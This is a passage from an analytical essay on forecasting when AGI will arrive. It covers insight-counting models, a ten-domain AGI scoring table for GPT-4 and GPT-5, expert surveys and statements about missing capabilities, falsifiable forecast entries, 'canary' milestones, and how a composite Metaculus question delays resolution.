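1. List the discoveries since 1945 that were at least as important as long short-term memory, a 1997 design that helps networks retain information over long sequences.
2. Fit a straight line to the running total.
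3. Guess what share of the discoveries needed for AI people have already made, or use a ready-made probability distribution for that share.
4. Extend the line until it reaches the full number.

The forecast depends largely on the guess about what share of the discoveries people have already made. Suppose the count starts at zero in 1945 and rises at a steady rate. If people had made 80% of the discoveries by 2018, they would finish in 2036. If they had made half, they would finish in 2091, and if they had made a tenth, around 2675. In Epoch AI's summary, the model gives a 4% chance of AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100. Epoch's staff gave the model only 3% of their total weight.

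The count of insights is doubtful. Reasoning models combined existing techniques, so people might disagree about whether they count as an insight. Discoveries also tend to look important only after people have built on them, so a list like this probably undercounts recent ones. And the model counts only insights, so it leaves out progress that comes from more computing power, such as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

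Epoch AI notes that the straight line could be too optimistic, because researchers may have found the easiest insights first, or too pessimistic, because growing investment may speed up discovery. A forecaster who works with a share instead of a list doesn't have to name the missing insights, but still has to guess how many there are.

AI could also speed up the research. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes earlier forecasting models that allow for this. If the rate of 0.2 breakthroughs a year doubled every two years, the chance of getting all four within five years would rise from 2% to 28%. The size of the speedup is hard to estimate. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that improvements to the model, mainly in how it treats automated research, moved its median date for fully automated coding by three to five years.

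### What the newer lists contain

Forecasts made now should start from the gaps that remain. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. It divides thinking into ten domains worth 10 points each, based on a theory that psychologists derived from a century of human test results.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Closest item on the older lists |
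|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Common sense |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Language understanding |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Mathematical reasoning |
| Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 | Planning, social understanding, learning from few examples |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | None |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | Learning that accumulates |
| Retrieving memories accurately and fluently | 4 | 4 | Answers that nobody can fully trust |
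| Vision | 0 | 4 | Perception |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 | None |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | None |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

Marcus and Brooks started from what they saw machines fail at, whereas these domains come from research on people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts this as a strength, because a system can't pass by excelling at a favourable subset of domains. But it also notes that the definition doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough.

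Some of the thresholds are low. GPT-4 already got full marks for common sense, which the test checks with questions such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. GPT-5 got full marks for planning, but the sample task is to fit three European cities into a 14-day trip, whereas Russell wanted machines that could plan a career.

The total can mislead too. GPT-5 came out about 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more, so a straight line would reach 100 in early 2029. But both models scored zero for storing memories, so their scores don't show when that ability will improve. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would still have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the scores lets strength in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. Multiplying the ten scores instead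 would give GPT-5 a total of zero because of its memory storage score.

A forecaster who cares about what the whole system can do should also count the long prompts and search tools that Hendrycks and colleagues regard as workarounds, if they work over months. The definition leaves out physical skill, so a system that scores 100 points might still be unable to do the household repairs on Brooks's list.

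In a panel's report on the future of the field, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a survey that asked more directly whether new ideas are needed. The Decoder reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and that 60% expected at least half of the methods needed for human-like thinking to be symbolic. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, the survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies.

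The survey counted people rather than averaging their probabilities, so its result doesn't mean that AGI has a 24% chance of arriving through scaling. It doesn't imply a long wait either. Someone who thinks each of four gaps has a 50% chance of closing without a new idea would put the chance that all four do at only 6%. That person would agree with the 76%, but could still put the chance of success within five years at 34%.

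Several prominent researchers have also said what they think is missing:

- Yann LeCun said in November 2025 that his new company would build systems that understand the physical world, have persistent memory, reason, and plan complex sequences of actions.
- Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that month that models generalise much worse than people. He expected a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years.
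- Sutton, whose *Bitter Lesson* argued for methods that exploit computation, told Patel that September that language models lack goals and don't learn from experience while in use.
- Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs. He named learning from few examples, continual learning, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning as gaps, and gave AGI a 50% chance by the end of the decade.

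The made-up rate of one breakthrough every five years gives a 63% chance of at least one within five years and a 26% chance of at least two. If the number needed is equally likely to be one or two, the chance of making enough breakthroughs in that time is 45%, close to Hassabis's figure. He can agree that ideas are missing and still expect a short wait because he thinks so few are needed.

The recent lists pay much less attention to grammar and everyday facts than the older ones did. They still include planning and understanding the physical world, which The Decoder also mentions in its account of the AAAI report. The biggest change is that continual learning and memory are now central. Marcus's list had no separate entry for them, though Russell's cumulative learning came close. As with the older lists, the agreement is not independent evidence, since Marcus and Bengio co-authored *A Definition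 of AGI*. A better reason to take continual learning seriously as a gap is the lack of good evidence that deployed systems can do it.

### Writing an entry that can turn out wrong

To use any of these gaps in a forecast, one has to write down five things about it. For continual learning, an entry might look like this, with probabilities chosen only for illustration:

1. Threshold: in the six-month test of accumulated learning, the copy of the model with experience of the company solves at least 20% more unfamiliar tasks than the new copy, and its lead grows over another six months.
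2. Date: the end of 2028.
3. Probability: 40% that some system passes by then.
4. Expected route: of that 40%, 25 points for better notes and longer prompts, 10 for a new training method, and 5 for a new kind of network.
5. What would count against the gap: existing systems already pass, so the gap was not real, or companies successfully give year-long jobs to systems that fail, so it matters less than people thought.

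If longer prompts turn out to be enough, anyone who insisted that a new kind of network was needed will have been wrong about the method, even if they predicted the date correctly.

The squared penalty that Damani and colleagues used in training can also score a forecast. Here the penalty would be (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 if a system passes in time and 0.4² = 0.16 if none does. Someone who always answered 50% would get 0.25 either way, so a useful forecaster should average less than that over many entries.

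If the gaps tend to close together, multiplying their individual probabilities will underestimate the probability that all of them close. But the list may be incomplete, so the forecast also needs an allowance for unlisted gaps. Three of the ten domains have no close counterpart on the older lists, which gives a rough idea of how much a list can miss. Not all three are serious obstacles, since a machine that is slow with a mouse can often use software in other ways.

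### Canaries

Some gaps are more useful to watch than others. Coal miners used to take canaries underground because bad air affected the birds before it affected people. Cremer and Whittlestone use the name for milestones that give early warning of much larger changes in AI. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask experts which milestones lie on the way to some important development, such as high-level machine intelligence.
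2. Have experts draw a map with an arrow from each milestone to the ones it would make easier.
3. Choose the milestones with many outgoing arrows, because reaching one of them could speed up progress on several others.

A canary therefore has to come early, so a gap that closes last is a poor canary even if it is essential. If flexible memory would make continual learning possible, and continual learning would make long projects possible, then flexible memory is the canary. A system that completes long projects would be much more important, but it would give hardly any warning.

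The method can fail if the map is wrong. The map puts symbol-like representations before grammar, so someone who waited for a separate breakthrough in those representations would have missed the progress in grammar. A canary therefore also needs a test of what systems can do, regardless of what mechanisms they contain.

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* takes a related approach. It describes a slow path to AGI and a fast one, then looks for early signs of which path the world is on. A sign is most informative when it is much more likely on one path than on the other. Suppose a system has a 60% chance of passing the six-month test by the end of 2028 on the fast path and 15% on the slow one. A pass would multiply the odds of the fast path by four. A forecaster learns nothing from a test that systems would pass on either path, however impressive the result.

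### A question that waits for its last part

Forecasters often combine several tests into one question, which hides progress on the separate parts. A well-known example is Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It requires a single system that can do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, by convincing judges in conversation that it is human;
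- score at least 90% on WinoGrande or a similar set of Winograd problems;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

Metaculus later changed the question's title to ask about "weakly general" AI. One copy of *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), with 1,581 forecasters, shows a median date of 14 October 2026. Another, with 1,674 forecasters, shows April 2027. By late July 2026, with about 1,800 forecasters, the median had moved later, to August 2028, even though AI had improved greatly.

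One reason may be that the question requires a single system to meet every condition. A system passed the WinoGrande threshold in 2021. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics in 2023, well above the 600 that marked the 75th percentile in 2016, though outsiders can't check how many SAT exams were in its training data. Go-Explore, a specialised program, had mastered the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* by 2019, but with far more than 100 hours of play. In 2025, judges in five-minute conversations took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, but the Loebner contest had last run in 2019. Someone would also have to choose to run the Atari test.

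Even without these complications, waiting for the last of several events takes longer than waiting for any particular one. If each of four tests has an independent random wait that averages two years, the average wait for all four is

2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) ≈ 4.2 years

The official date could also come before anybody notices that the conditions have been met, because Metaculus uses the day the successful system and its capabilities were first publicly described, even if the judges decide later. With four separate questions, forecasters would have seen in 2021 that the Winograd condition had been met, and they could have asked then whether meeting it had brought machines any closer to common sense.
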